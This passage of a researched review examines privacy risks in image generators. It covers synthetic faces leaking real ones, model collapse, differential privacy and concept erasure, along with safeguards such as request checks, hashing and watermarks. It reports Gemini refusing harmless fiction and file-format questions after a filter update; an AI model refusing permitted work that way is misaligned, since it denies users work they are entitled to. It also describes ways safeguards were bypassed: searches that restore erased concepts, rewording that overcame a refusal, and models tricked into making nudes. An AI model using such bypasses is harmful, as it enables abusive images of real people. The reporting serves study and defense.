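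Measurements of AI-generated images cover particular sites. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that 12.33% of the images in election posts on X were AI-generated, and that a tenth of the people who shared such images accounted for 80% of them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found generated imagery in about 25% of top search results on TikTok and 4.9% on Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that over 300 million such images were uploaded in three years, a figure it takes from a photo producer's blog.

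None of these shares is a reliable estimate of the share in a training set. Crawlers may miss much of what people see inside an app, and some developers leave out stock sites. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million pictures that came from a list of blocked sites, including well-known stock agencies. Total output is a poor guide too. *LatentStore* (2026) gives more than 34 million pictures a day for Midjourney and over 2 billion a month for Adobe's Firefly, but people probably never post most of them on a public page.

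Several developers try to remove generated pictures that end up in their training data by accident. *Imagen 3* (2024) reports that Google removed them so that its model would not learn their flaws and biases. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes starting with over 10 billion pictures, using a detector to remove generated ones, and dropping every source that contained a high proportion of them. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes screening for generated pictures because their hidden flaws limit how good the next model can become.

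Quality is the motive in all three, but the filters should also catch some fake pictures of real people. If we assume that 5% of a pool of 10 billion images were generated and that the detector missed a tenth of those, 50 million generated images would remain. Detection is hard. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), researchers spent considerable time on individual social media posts and still found no clear signs of generation in some that the platform had labelled as AI.

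### Real faces in synthetic face sets

The best evidence that personal data survives in generated pictures comes from face recognition. Researchers used to train face recognition programs on millions of photographs scraped without proper consent, and the makers of some large collections have withdrawn them. A popular alternative is to train on generated pictures of people who don't exist. But the image generator learned from real photographs, so real faces can reappear in its pictures.

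Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, checked six such sets. They computed a face embedding for every picture in each set and for every photograph its generator was trained on, compared all the pairs, and looked at the 1,500 most similar ones by eye. They published only examples on which several observers all agreed. They ignored pictures of children because both software and people find it hard to tell whether two pictures show the same child.

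All six sets contained leaked faces, even DCFace, whose makers had already deleted pictures that resembled the training photographs too closely. The study does not report a leak rate, so leaks could be rare or common.

Software could in principle measure the rate of leakage by counting how many synthetic faces match a real one. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that a face recognition program would match almost every synthetic picture to somebody in the training photographs, and they warned against treating this as proof of leakage. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) applied such a count to nine synthetic sets and included comparisons with real collections that had not been used to make them. In many of those comparisons, the count still classed 100% of the synthetic faces as leaked.

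Accidental matches explain much of this. Suppose a program wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of strangers. CASIA-WebFace, a collection that several of the generators trained on, has about 494,000 photographs, so an invented face compared with all of them would match about 494 by accident. The match rate also depends heavily on the program used. For one synthetic set and one real collection, it was 0.3% with one program and 97.4% with another.

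Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore ask whether synthetic faces are closer to real people than real people are to one another. Let $x_S$ be the similarity between a random synthetic face and the real face most like it. Let $x_R$ be the similarity between a random real face and the most similar face of somebody else. Their score, averaged over five recognition programs, amounts to

$$SO = 100 \times P(x_S > x_R)$$

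A score of 50 means that invented people resemble real ones about as much as real strangers resemble each other, and a higher score suggests leakage. To check the measure, the researchers mixed real photographs into a synthetic set, and the score rose as they added more.

The score can describe single pictures or the average face of each invented person:

| Synthetic set | Compared with | Score, single pictures | Score, average faces |
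|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | 27.5 | 45.3 |

Three of the nine sets score above 50 when compared with the real collections behind them, and DCFace has the highest score of the other six. Its score is consistent with the leaks found in DCFace in 2024, because a few real faces among half a million pictures would barely change an average. The gap between the two columns also shows that the generators rarely copied a photograph and instead produced new pictures of the same person, which is identity memorization.

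In CemiFace, the worst case, each invented person has 55 pictures, five of which turned out to be copies of a real photograph. Without those five, the score for average faces was still 89. The leaked faces came from WebFace4M. The generator had not trained on that collection, but a separate face recognition program had, and it supplied the generator with the identities to draw. Deleting someone's photographs from the generator's training set would therefore not have kept their face out of the generated pictures.

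### From one generator to the next

The fear is that real faces will pass from one image generator to the next through generated pictures. Synthetic face sets show that one model can reproduce real faces, but they are normally used to train face recognition programs, so they don't show whether a second image generator trained on them would reproduce those faces too.

Research on distillation comes close to testing this. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) distilled teacher models that had memorized small training sets into student models. With a training set of 3,000 tiny pictures, 21.68% of the teacher's outputs closely resembled a training picture, compared with 2.83% of the student's. With 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the share fell from 18.57% to 1.68%. The students' pictures were about as good as the teachers', so lower quality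 does not explain the drop.

The gain was much smaller with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 200 pictures, each repeated ten times, to make it memorize them. In one setting, distillation lowered the highest similarity to any training picture only from 0.60 to 0.58.

These results suggest that copying weakens between teacher and student, but they don't settle whether it also weakens when a developer downloads millions of another model's outputs and trains on them. In this kind of distillation, the student starts from a copy of an existing model and learns to make consistent guesses along the teacher's path from noise to picture. It does not train on the teacher's finished pictures.

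Fine-tuning a diffusion model on its own generated pictures can, however, make it leak more of its original training data. *Shake to Leak* (2024) did this with generated pictures chosen to resemble the private ones the researchers wanted to recover. The models had already been trained on the private photographs, so this shows that training on generated pictures can bring out what a model has memorized, but not that it can pass those memorized photographs to a new model.

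The claim that exposure compounds from one generation of models to the next is an inference. Each step is plausible, and researchers have observed some of the steps separately, but nobody seems to have measured the whole process.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows which pictures would be at risk if the inference is right. Suppose a picture has $c$ copies in a training set. The trained model reproduces it at a rate of $q$ per output, and $M$ of the model's outputs enter the next training set. The expected number of copies there, if the originals are still present, is

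$$c' = c + qM$$

Take 100 million outputs and two very different pictures:

| | Widely repeated picture | Picture on one blog |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at the start, $c$ | 100 | 1 |
| Rate per output, $q$ | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| Expected new copies, $qM$ | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Copies in the next set, $c'$ | 200 | 1.0001 |

The repeated picture doubles. For Ilse Varrow's jetty picture there is about one chance in 10,000 that even a single generated copy gets in.

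Growth after that depends on $q$. If $q$ stays at one in a million, the repeated picture gains 100 copies each time, and the count goes from 200 to 300 to 400. But more copies make memorization more likely, so $q$ may rise. If it rises in proportion to the number of copies, the count goes from 200 to 400 to 800.

The value of $M$ is realistic, since Nvidia's developers used about half as many pictures from Z-Image. The value of $q$ is probably too high for a photograph of a person. It combines the chance that a user makes a request that could bring the picture out with the chance that the model then copies it. Suppose the model copies the picture in 2% of its responses to such requests, which is about the lowest rate that the 2023 search of Stable Diffusion would have detected. To reach this $q$, one request in 20,000 would have to be of that kind. Requests for one minor public figure by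 name are unlikely to be that common, but requests for a plain T-shirt could well be, so the people who model clothes for online shops are probably the most exposed.

Deduplication breaks the loop in two places. It cuts the hundred original copies to one before the first model trains, which lowers $q$. It also merges generated copies with the original when the next training set is assembled, so the count starts again from one. It doesn't have to be perfect, because even in the doubling case the count shrinks as long as the software removes more than half of the copies. If it removes 90% of the 200 copies, 20 remain.

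Aubin and colleagues first looked for copies using a simple fingerprint of each picture, which works for resized or recompressed copies but often fails for flipped or cropped ones. They then used SSCD, the copy detection program, and merged pairs that scored 0.75 or more. This removed another 5.22 million pictures from a pool that included the generated ones.

Deduplication would still miss some copies. A generated copy that scored 0.72 would count as a leak by the strict standard of extraction studies but would not be merged. Shop pictures of the same model with a different design on the shirt may also remain. The software also keeps a generated copy if the original was never in the set or has been deleted, for example because the woman in a T-shirt photograph persuaded the maker of a new training set to remove it. Aubin and colleagues' collection includes 13.8 million pictures from models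 whose training sets are not public, so an outsider can't check those pictures against the photographs that the models learned from.

### Could a fake become part of what a model learns about someone?

If someone posts fake sexual images of a real woman beside her name and a crawler collects them, a later model trained on them could associate her name with her face, with sexual scenes, or with both.

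Most large developers have filters that would stop many of these pictures. Aubin and colleagues ran three detectors for sexual content and removed any picture that at least one flagged. Filters for generated pictures would catch some of the rest. Many developers also now use a program to write new captions, which helps because a caption such as "a woman on a jetty" can't teach a model anybody's name. *Imagen 3* used original captions alongside new ones but filtered out captions with personally identifiable information.

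Most private people are also protected because too few pictures of them are online. Verma and colleagues estimated that a model starts to imitate a face after 200 to 600 captioned pictures, and a woman with three fakes online is far below that range. A film star is already far above it, so the model can learn her face without fakes, but they could strengthen the link between her name and sexual scenes. People in between may be most at risk. A singer with a small following, for example, might have 50 captioned photographs online and 300 fakes made by a persistent harasser. Together these would reach the range in which imitation begins, and most of what the model learned about her would be false.

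The risk is probably higher for models that hobbyists fine-tune to make sexual pictures. These hobbyists want sexual content, so they have no reason to filter it out. If they collect it from forums and image boards, they will pick up fakes of real people, often without knowing it.

False pictures without nudity would pass a sexual content filter. The invented portrait of Ilse Varrow in the article about the court case is harmless to later models as long as it is a single picture. If 300 websites republished it, deduplication would reduce the copies to one. But if 300 websites each asked a generator for a portrait of her, the files would all be different, and deduplication would not remove them. The portraits would show the general type of person her name suggests, and a later model might learn that she looks like that.

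All of this follows from how models learn names and faces. But there seem to be no measurements of how many fakes of real people are in any training set, or of whether those fakes have changed what a model draws.

### Does reuse make models worse?

The best-known worry about generated training data is "model collapse", which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the loss of performance when generative models train on more and more AI-generated data. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term in 2024 by training language models on the output of earlier ones. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and the text eventually became useless. Alemohammad and colleagues had reported something similar for image generators in 2023. Without enough fresh real pictures in each round of training, either the quality or the variety of the results kept falling.

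*Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022) gave an even earlier warning. In its experiment, three million pictures made with Stable Diffusion replaced real ones in training sets. Models trained on these sets did worse at several tasks, partly because the generated pictures were less varied.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that these experiments usually throw the old data away, which developers have no reason to do. If generated data joins the real data instead of replacing it, the damage stays limited. In the simplest case they analysed mathematically, discarding the old data makes the error after $n$ rounds $n$ times as large as after one. Keeping it multiplies the error by only

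$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the pile.

Later work is divided on whether including real data in training prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) lists results in which models remain stable if the share of real data stays high enough, and one by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses diffusion models that train on fresh real data and their own output in every round, and describes a gradual drift away from the real pictures.

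Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can collapse by this definition without becoming useless. Gerstgrasser's result rules out errors that grow without limit, but a model trained on a mixture of real and generated data could still do somewhat worse than one trained only on real data.

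Aubin and colleagues tried one round of mixing generated and real training pictures with six image generators. The distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better, was 8.1 with only real training pictures, 7.2 when 75% were generated, and 15.0 when all were. Variety stayed about the same until all the training pictures were generated, when it fell by a fifth. One round is weak evidence about the effects of ten, but the result helps explain why developers are comfortable with 13%.

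Lower image quality, such as dull faces or badly drawn hands, is not itself a privacy harm. Model collapse might even protect some people, because it removes rare content first and unusual photographs are easier to identify as training data.

Training on generated images could affect privacy indirectly in two ways. First, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* argues that diffusion models trained repeatedly on generated pictures shift from making new pictures to copying their training set. By then the training set is mostly generated, so the copying would hurt a real person only if the generated pictures already showed her. Second, the usual remedy for collapse is to add fresh, real pictures, and private photographs are a large supply of them, which gives developers who worry about collapse a commercial reason to want people's uploads.

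### When does synthetic data protect people?

Many researchers see generated data as a solution to privacy problems. A hospital could share generated scans instead of real ones, and a face recognition company could train on generated faces. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), which shares some authors with the 2026 leakage study, argues in its subtitle that synthetic datasets can give reliable recognition "without privacy compromise".

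Synthetic face sets do offer some privacy protection. Whoever receives one gets no names and few or no real photographs, and six of the nine sets tested in 2026 showed no leakage overall. But all nine depended on real faces at some stage. The invented people in one set, Digi2Real, came from 511 head scans, but the generator that made them look realistic was trained on about 42 million photographs. Using synthetic faces means people's photographs aren't passed on again, but those photographs were still collected without consent in the first place.

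Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead of a hope. Imagine running the training process twice, once with Ilse's photograph and once without. Training involves random choices, so either run could end in many different models. The process $A$ is differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one picture, and for any group of results $R$,

$$P[A(D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in R]+\delta$$

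The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With a small $\varepsilon$, the two runs are so alike that the finished model gives almost no clue as to whether the photograph was there. If somebody starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance, the model can raise that belief to at most the following level, ignoring $\delta$:

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible belief afterwards |
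|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

"Differentially private" therefore means little without the number.

The guarantee also covers everything made from the model later, including its pictures and any models trained on them. If the first model has a small budget, its chance of reproducing Ilse's photograph can hardly be higher than if the photograph had not been in its training data, and training later models on its pictures can't weaken that protection.

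Differentially private training lowers image quality. The usual method, which adds noise to every change in the weights, failed in the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10. The practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes refinements for diffusion models, such as averaging over several noisy versions of each picture. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) still finds that differentially private training makes the results significantly less useful. It proposes a different guarantee, which adjusts the protection to the finished add-on instead of to every training step. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve differentially private methods. At a strict privacy budget of 0.2, methods that add noise to a few summary features of the pictures did better than those that add it to the weight changes.

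The guarantee can also fail to protect people who appear in several pictures, because it normally applies to one picture and weakens with each additional picture of the same person. With 30 photographs, a budget of 0.2 becomes 6, and the highest possible belief rises from 55% to 99.8%. Copies of the same picture weaken the guarantee in the same way, so deduplication matters here too.

To preserve quality, developers often apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning a model on sensitive pictures, after it has already trained on web pictures. This creates another gap, because the guarantee may not hold for anyone whose data is in both sets, as *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) points out. The patient who found their own medical records in LAION-5B could be affected if their hospital took a model pretrained on that collection and fine-tuned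 it on those records.

Evaluation can also violate differential privacy. Gong and colleagues found that researchers commonly test several programs trained on the synthetic pictures and report the one that scores best on the real, sensitive pictures. Choosing a program this way uses the private data without any protection, and it makes the method look better than it is.

Even a flawless guarantee covers only training, so it would not hinder the colleague who uploads Ilse's photograph to an editing tool.

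## Which safeguards reduce the risks, and by how much?

To stop Ilse Varrow's colleague, developers can limit what a model can draw or what a service will accept. They try to do this at every stage, from choosing the training pictures to marking the finished ones. Researchers have measured the early safeguards much better than the later ones, mostly on old versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Leaving pictures out of the training set

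Image generators are bad at depicting things that rarely appear in their training data. OpenAI researchers trained one version of GLIDE, an early image generator, on a dataset without people and could not get it to produce an image of a person. Such a model could not be used to make sexual images of real people, but few people would want to use it.

Developers usually remove less. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed sexual pictures from its training data, which weakened but did not end the model's ability to draw them. Thorn, a child protection charity, and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that contains adult sexual pictures, because a model can combine the two. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

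*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tests whether removing pictures of children from training data helps prevent a model from generating such material. The researchers could not lawfully experiment with abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. The best one caught 93.9% of the pictures with a child but also flagged 35% of those without one. For a collection of 34 million pictures of faces from LAION, they had to use a detector that needed less computation and caught 87.3%. They estimated that this left about 519,000 pictures of children in the collection.

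They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered collections and paid online raters to judge whether the results showed a child with glasses. If one request succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The researchers calculated how many requests would bring this chance to 95%. The filtered models needed between 7 and 12, depending on the collection and the wording, which means that more than one in five requests still succeeded. CISPA, the German research centre where the lead author works, puts the extra effort at about ten requests at most. When the success rate $r$ is small, the number of requests needed is roughly $3/r$, so a filter would have to cut the success rate to 0.3% to force people to try 1,000 times.

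Filtering had a larger effect on the children's apparent age, which rose on average from about 7.5 to about 15. It also changed pictures unrelated to abuse. The model trained on faces had more trouble drawing playgrounds, drew mothers as older, and more often produced a painting when asked for a picture of a woman. A detector with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but introduced others.

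None of this helped once the researchers fine-tuned the models. They trained filtered and unfiltered models on eight photographs of each of three child actors, and found no significant difference in how recognisable the children were. They also simulated perfect filtering with a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character at first, but after fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

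The researchers conclude that filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. Someone with a downloaded model can easily make a dozen attempts, but on a hosted service the provider could notice any of them. The study tested filtering alone, so filtering is probably more useful in combination with other safeguards than the results show.

### Training a model to avoid something

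Concept erasure starts from a finished model, which saves the cost of training a new one. According to Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, most methods teach the model to treat the unwanted concept as a neutral one or as an empty request. *CRCE* (2025) describes an influential method from 2023, known as ESD, which works like this:

1. The developer makes a second copy of the model. One copy stays frozen and the other will change.
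2. The computer gives the frozen copy a noisy picture and has it guess the noise twice, once for a request naming the unwanted concept and once for an empty request.
3. The difference between the two guesses shows which way the concept pulls the picture. The computer sets a target that pulls the opposite way.
4. It adjusts the second copy's weights until that copy answers the unwanted request with the target.

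In symbols, the target is

$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. This is nearly the formula that makes a generator follow requests more closely, with the sign reversed. Suppose that at one pixel the frozen copy guesses 0.2 for the empty request and 0.5 for the concept. With $\eta=1$ the target is −0.1. With $\eta=0$ it is 0.2, so the concept's name would have no more effect than saying nothing.

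Other methods retrain only the text encoder and leave the image network unchanged. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each unwanted request with a harmless one that keeps the rest of the scene, such as a woman in a garden without clothes and the same woman in a summer dress. It then trains the encoder until a second program can no longer distinguish the encoder's outputs for the two requests. The training takes a few seconds.

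Bui and colleagues found that replacing every unwanted concept with the same neutral one unnecessarily damages the model's ability to generate other concepts, and they choose a separate replacement for each.

### How much of the concept is left

Erasure works well against plain requests for a celebrity but much less well against unsafe content. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five methods on 206 concepts, including 50 celebrities and seven kinds of unsafe content, such as sexual, hateful and self-harm pictures. The table shows, for three of the methods, how often the concept was absent from the generated pictures.

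| Model | Celebrity, by name | Unsafe content, by name | Unsafe content, from a long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unaltered | 10.3% | 47.1% | 60.6% |
| After ESD | 96.8% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| After UCE | 99.7% | 62.4% | 66.7% |
| After MACE | 97.3% | 81.4% | 65.5% |

A celebrity's face is easier to erase from a model than nudity because the celebrity's name is almost the only way to prompt for it. Even before erasure, the model rarely drew the right person from a description. People can describe nudity in many ways, so breaking the model's link to one word removes much less of it.

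Erasure also damages related concepts. After ESD erased one celebrity, the model's success at drawing similar celebrities fell from 82.2% to 68.6%. *UnHype* (2026) reports that erasing nudity also partly suppressed "nude" lipstick, naked mole rats and drawings from anatomy textbooks. Wei and colleagues found that several methods raised the share of men and white people in the pictures. They also found that generation slowed from 2.5 seconds a picture to between 4.3 and 19.8 seconds. Farashah and colleagues point out that methods that only change the weights shouldn't add any calculation. The delay therefore probably comes from the test software.

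A picture without the concept doesn't show that the model has lost it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish models that steer around a concept from models that can no longer draw it. They tested ten objects and three art styles, first with ordinary requests and then with an automated search for inputs that would bring the concept back:

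| Method | Concept drawn on an ordinary request | Concept drawn after the search | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, narrow version | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All four appear to have worked if you look only at the first column. The last two resist the search but lose many unrelated abilities. STEREO also did less well on a different test, in which the original model began a picture and the altered one finished it, with the concept returning in 21.2% of cases.

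Erasing a concept from a model can make it much worse at following ordinary requests. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, a paper from November 2026, compares several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, SAeUron, erased its targets every time, but the score for how well ordinary pictures matched their requests fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method, CeFlune, erased its targets 96.83% of the time and kept the score at 24.57, so a good compromise is possible, at least for the concepts tested.

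Nudity seems especially hard to remove. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) took models altered to remove a concept and gave them a signal drawn from the inner workings of the original model. Nudity came back in 48% to 77% of pictures across the five erasure methods tested, compared with 6% or less for a random signal. Most art styles and copyrighted characters did not come back. The signal carries information about the concept, so part of what returned may have come from the signal and not from the altered model. The test also needs access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user of a hosted service couldn't run it.

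When developers release a model, users can unintentionally undo the erasure of a concept by fine-tuning the model on unrelated images. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the altered models on four pictures of a dog, as a hobbyist might do with a pet. When guns had been erased with ESD, the share of tests in which the model drew a gun rose from 2% to 24%. With the method Li and colleagues propose, which does not change the parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to preserve, the share rose only from 0% to 6%. They acknowledge that neither their method nor any similar one is guaranteed to withstand someone deliberately retraining the model on the erased concept.

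### Erasing one person

Several teams have adapted erasure to individual faces, usually by breaking the link between a person's name and their face. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) generates 64 pictures of a celebrity, edits each one to show just "a man" or "a woman", and trains the model on the pairs. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes removing up to 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single graphics card, with little harm to the model's other output.

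At that speed, a developer could honour thousands of opt-outs from famous people before each release. This wouldn't help Ilse, because the model already can't draw her from her name.

Much less research addresses her problem, the supplied photograph. *IREU* (2026) works on portrait generators that take a picture of a person as input. It retrains the program that converts the picture into numbers, so that a chosen person's photograph produces somebody else's face while other people's photographs still work. *PIU* (2026) does something similar for a model that generates images from a face embedding. It reports that it suppressed the chosen faces and kept the others realistic, and calls this kind of removal "largely unexplored".

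Both approaches require the developer to know which face the model should forget. To benefit, Ilse would have to give a photograph to every company whose tool her colleague might use, even though she wants fewer strangers to have her picture. This might still be better than a permanent database of face embeddings if the developer deleted the photograph after training, but she would have to do it again for each new model.

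### Checks on requests and finished pictures

A hosted provider can also check inputs and outputs without changing the model. One program checks the request, another may check any uploaded photograph, and a third checks the generated image before the user sees it. The last check matters most for fake nudes because it doesn't depend on how the user asked for the image.

Combining checks helps a great deal if they make different mistakes. Suppose the request check misses 20% of abusive requests and the picture check misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, 2% get past both. In practice the misses are probably related, since a request that looks innocent may also lead to a picture in a grey area, so more than 2% would get through.

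Each added check also refuses some harmless requests, so wrong refusals increase as checks are added. A service that handles 100 million ordinary requests a month and wrongly refuses one in 200 would turn away 500,000. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that after an update in late August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app complained that it refused harmless fiction and even a question about file formats. The app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86. A critical blog gathered these complaints, and nobody outside Google knows the rate of wrong refusals.

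Providers rarely publish how much abuse their checks stop. The best public evidence is the drop in revealing pictures after xAI's January limits, though part of that drop came from restricting who could use the tool. The checks of better-prepared companies are not reliable either. In October 2026, researchers reported that they could still get new image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nudes (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes*, 2026, summarising an Ars Technica article).

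### Refusing to edit real people

A provider could refuse to edit any photograph of a real person. This would have stopped the colleague, but it would also stop people from brightening a wedding picture. Companies therefore refuse only some kinds of edit, and have to decide which ones harm the person shown.

A small test by *The Guardian* in October 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), suggests that chatbots' safeguards mostly screen for bare skin. A reporter gave chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request, but both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that taking off a dress would expose the body, while a hijab covers the head. It later accepted that showing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab can be a serious violation of her privacy. Gemini refused at first but complied when the reporter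 reworded the request.

The newspaper ran the test because a French member of parliament had posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her hair and arms uncovered. Nobody has established which software he used, if any. A filter that looks for nudity would have let the picture through because it contained none.

Gemini's first answer came closer to a rule based on the person's wishes. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Gemini at first declined because it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent. This is a sound principle for photographs of real people, though the woman in the test picture did not exist. But a chatbot cannot ask the person shown. Unless companies find a workable test of consent, they will have to keep guessing which edits people would object to, and some guesses will be wrong.

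### What makers of open models do instead

Checks are separate programs, and a downloaded model works just as well without them, so makers of open models concentrate on safeguards they can apply before release. Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, says it removed sexual material from the training data of its 2025 photo-editing model, worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to exclude known abuse images, and trained the finished model further to resist misuse, including misuse of supplied photographs. It also offers its strongest models only as hosted services. Licences are another common safeguard. Since July 2025, Stability AI's rules have banned using its technology to make sexually explicit content. A licence gives the company grounds to act against a business that breaks it, but little power over an anonymous person at home.

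These measures still do some good, because a user has to find or make an altered version and some people won't bother. But altered versions are easy to find, as the thousands of shared likeness models show, so these measures probably have a much smaller effect than a check on a hosted service.

There are also good arguments for releasing models openly. Outsiders could measure memorization, leaked faces and failed erasure in Stable Diffusion only because they could download it, and there is little comparable evidence about commercial systems. Open models also let people retouch family photographs at home without sending them to a company that may train on them, and let artists and small firms work without being blocked by one provider's mistaken refusals. Since capable open models already exist and nobody can recall them, withholding a new one prevents only the additional harm it would cause.

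The last argument is the strongest, but it also shows where the case is weakest. A new open model adds almost no risk if it is only better at drawing landscapes, but it adds considerable risk if it is better than existing models at preserving a stranger's face from a single photograph. Its developer also can't withdraw it if it causes harm. The privacy argument has a similar flaw, because editing at home protects the privacy of whoever holds the photograph, including Ilse's colleague, but not necessarily that of the person in it.

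### Matching known images

The most reliable way to find further copies of a harmful picture is to match hashes. Services mostly use perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA, which still match when a copy has been resized. A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a tiny grey grid and records which square is brighter in each of 64 neighbouring pairs. Two pictures match if their hashes differ for only a few pairs.

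How many disagreements to allow is the hard choice. If the answers for unrelated pictures were random, the chance that two of them disagreed on at most $k$ of the 64 would be

$$\frac{\binom{64}{0}+\binom{64}{1}+\dots+\binom{64}{k}}{2^{64}}$$

For $k=5$ this is about one in two trillion, and for $k=10$ about one in 100 million. These small chances add up because a service compares each picture with a long list. With 16 million entries, about the size of the lists LAION used, the chance that an innocent picture matches at least one entry by accident is seven in a million for $k=5$ and about 15 in 100 for $k=10$. Real systems use longer hashes and real pictures aren't random, but the same problem explains how Amazon's loose setting could produce so many false reports.

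Matching pictures against a list of known images costs little and protects training sets, uploads and social networks, but it cannot recognise a newly generated picture until someone has found it and added it to the list. For new material, companies need software that judges what a picture shows. OpenAI released such a tool for detecting child sexual abuse images in November 2026 (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), the tool found nearly as many abuse images among ChatGPT uploads as before while sending 48% fewer pictures to human reviewers. This reduces reviewers' work and the number of innocent pictures they see.

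Adults can also use a matching service. StopNCII, which a British charity runs, computes a hash of the picture on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating companies, so victims don't have to show anyone the picture. It accepts generated pictures, but the victim needs a copy of the fake, and only participating companies will look for it.

### Marks that show a picture was generated

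Companies mark generated pictures in two ways. The first is to attach to the file a signed record identifying the tool that made the picture. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI back a common standard for these records, Content Credentials, and OpenAI has added them to its pictures since 2024. The record is exact and hard to forge, but it is easy to lose because many websites strip it from uploads and screenshots never contain it.

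The second is an invisible watermark in the pixels, such as Google's SynthID. Suppose the watermark consists of 100 faint yes-or-no signals, and the detector knows the correct value of each. An unmarked picture would match about 50 of them by chance. If recompression spoils 20 signals in a marked picture, 80 still match, and the chance of an unmarked picture matching that many is less than one in a billion. The detector can therefore still recognize the watermark after ordinary handling. But researchers have repeatedly shown that determined people can remove such watermarks, and users of open-weight models can often skip the marking step.

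A mark is therefore good evidence that a picture is generated, but a missing mark is not evidence that it is real. If someone sent Ilse's employer a generated picture of her stealing from a shop, a surviving mark could quickly clear her. It would help far less against a fake nude, which does harm whether or not people believe it is real. Marks also help developers keep generated pictures out of later training sets, and investigators can use a mark that names the tool to work out which company to ask for records.

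### Noise that people add to their own photographs

People can also alter a photograph before they post it. The software looks for a change $\delta$ that is too small to notice and that confuses an image generator as much as possible. In its simplest form, it solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta)\quad\text{where every } |\delta_i|\le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph and $L$ is the model's error on it. The limit lets each colour value change by up to about 3% of its range. PhotoGuard (MIT, 2023) is designed to spoil edits of a supplied photograph, and Anti-DreamBooth (2023) is designed to spoil fine-tuning on someone's face.

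Adding protective noise to a photo requires nothing from the companies, but a person has to choose the noise before knowing which model a stranger will use, and cannot update it on copies that others have already saved. The stranger can keep trying, including with newer models. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind tested the best-known tools for artists in 2024 and found that none of them protected reliably against someone willing to make a modest effort. Those tools are meant to protect an artist's style rather than a face, but they work on the same principle.

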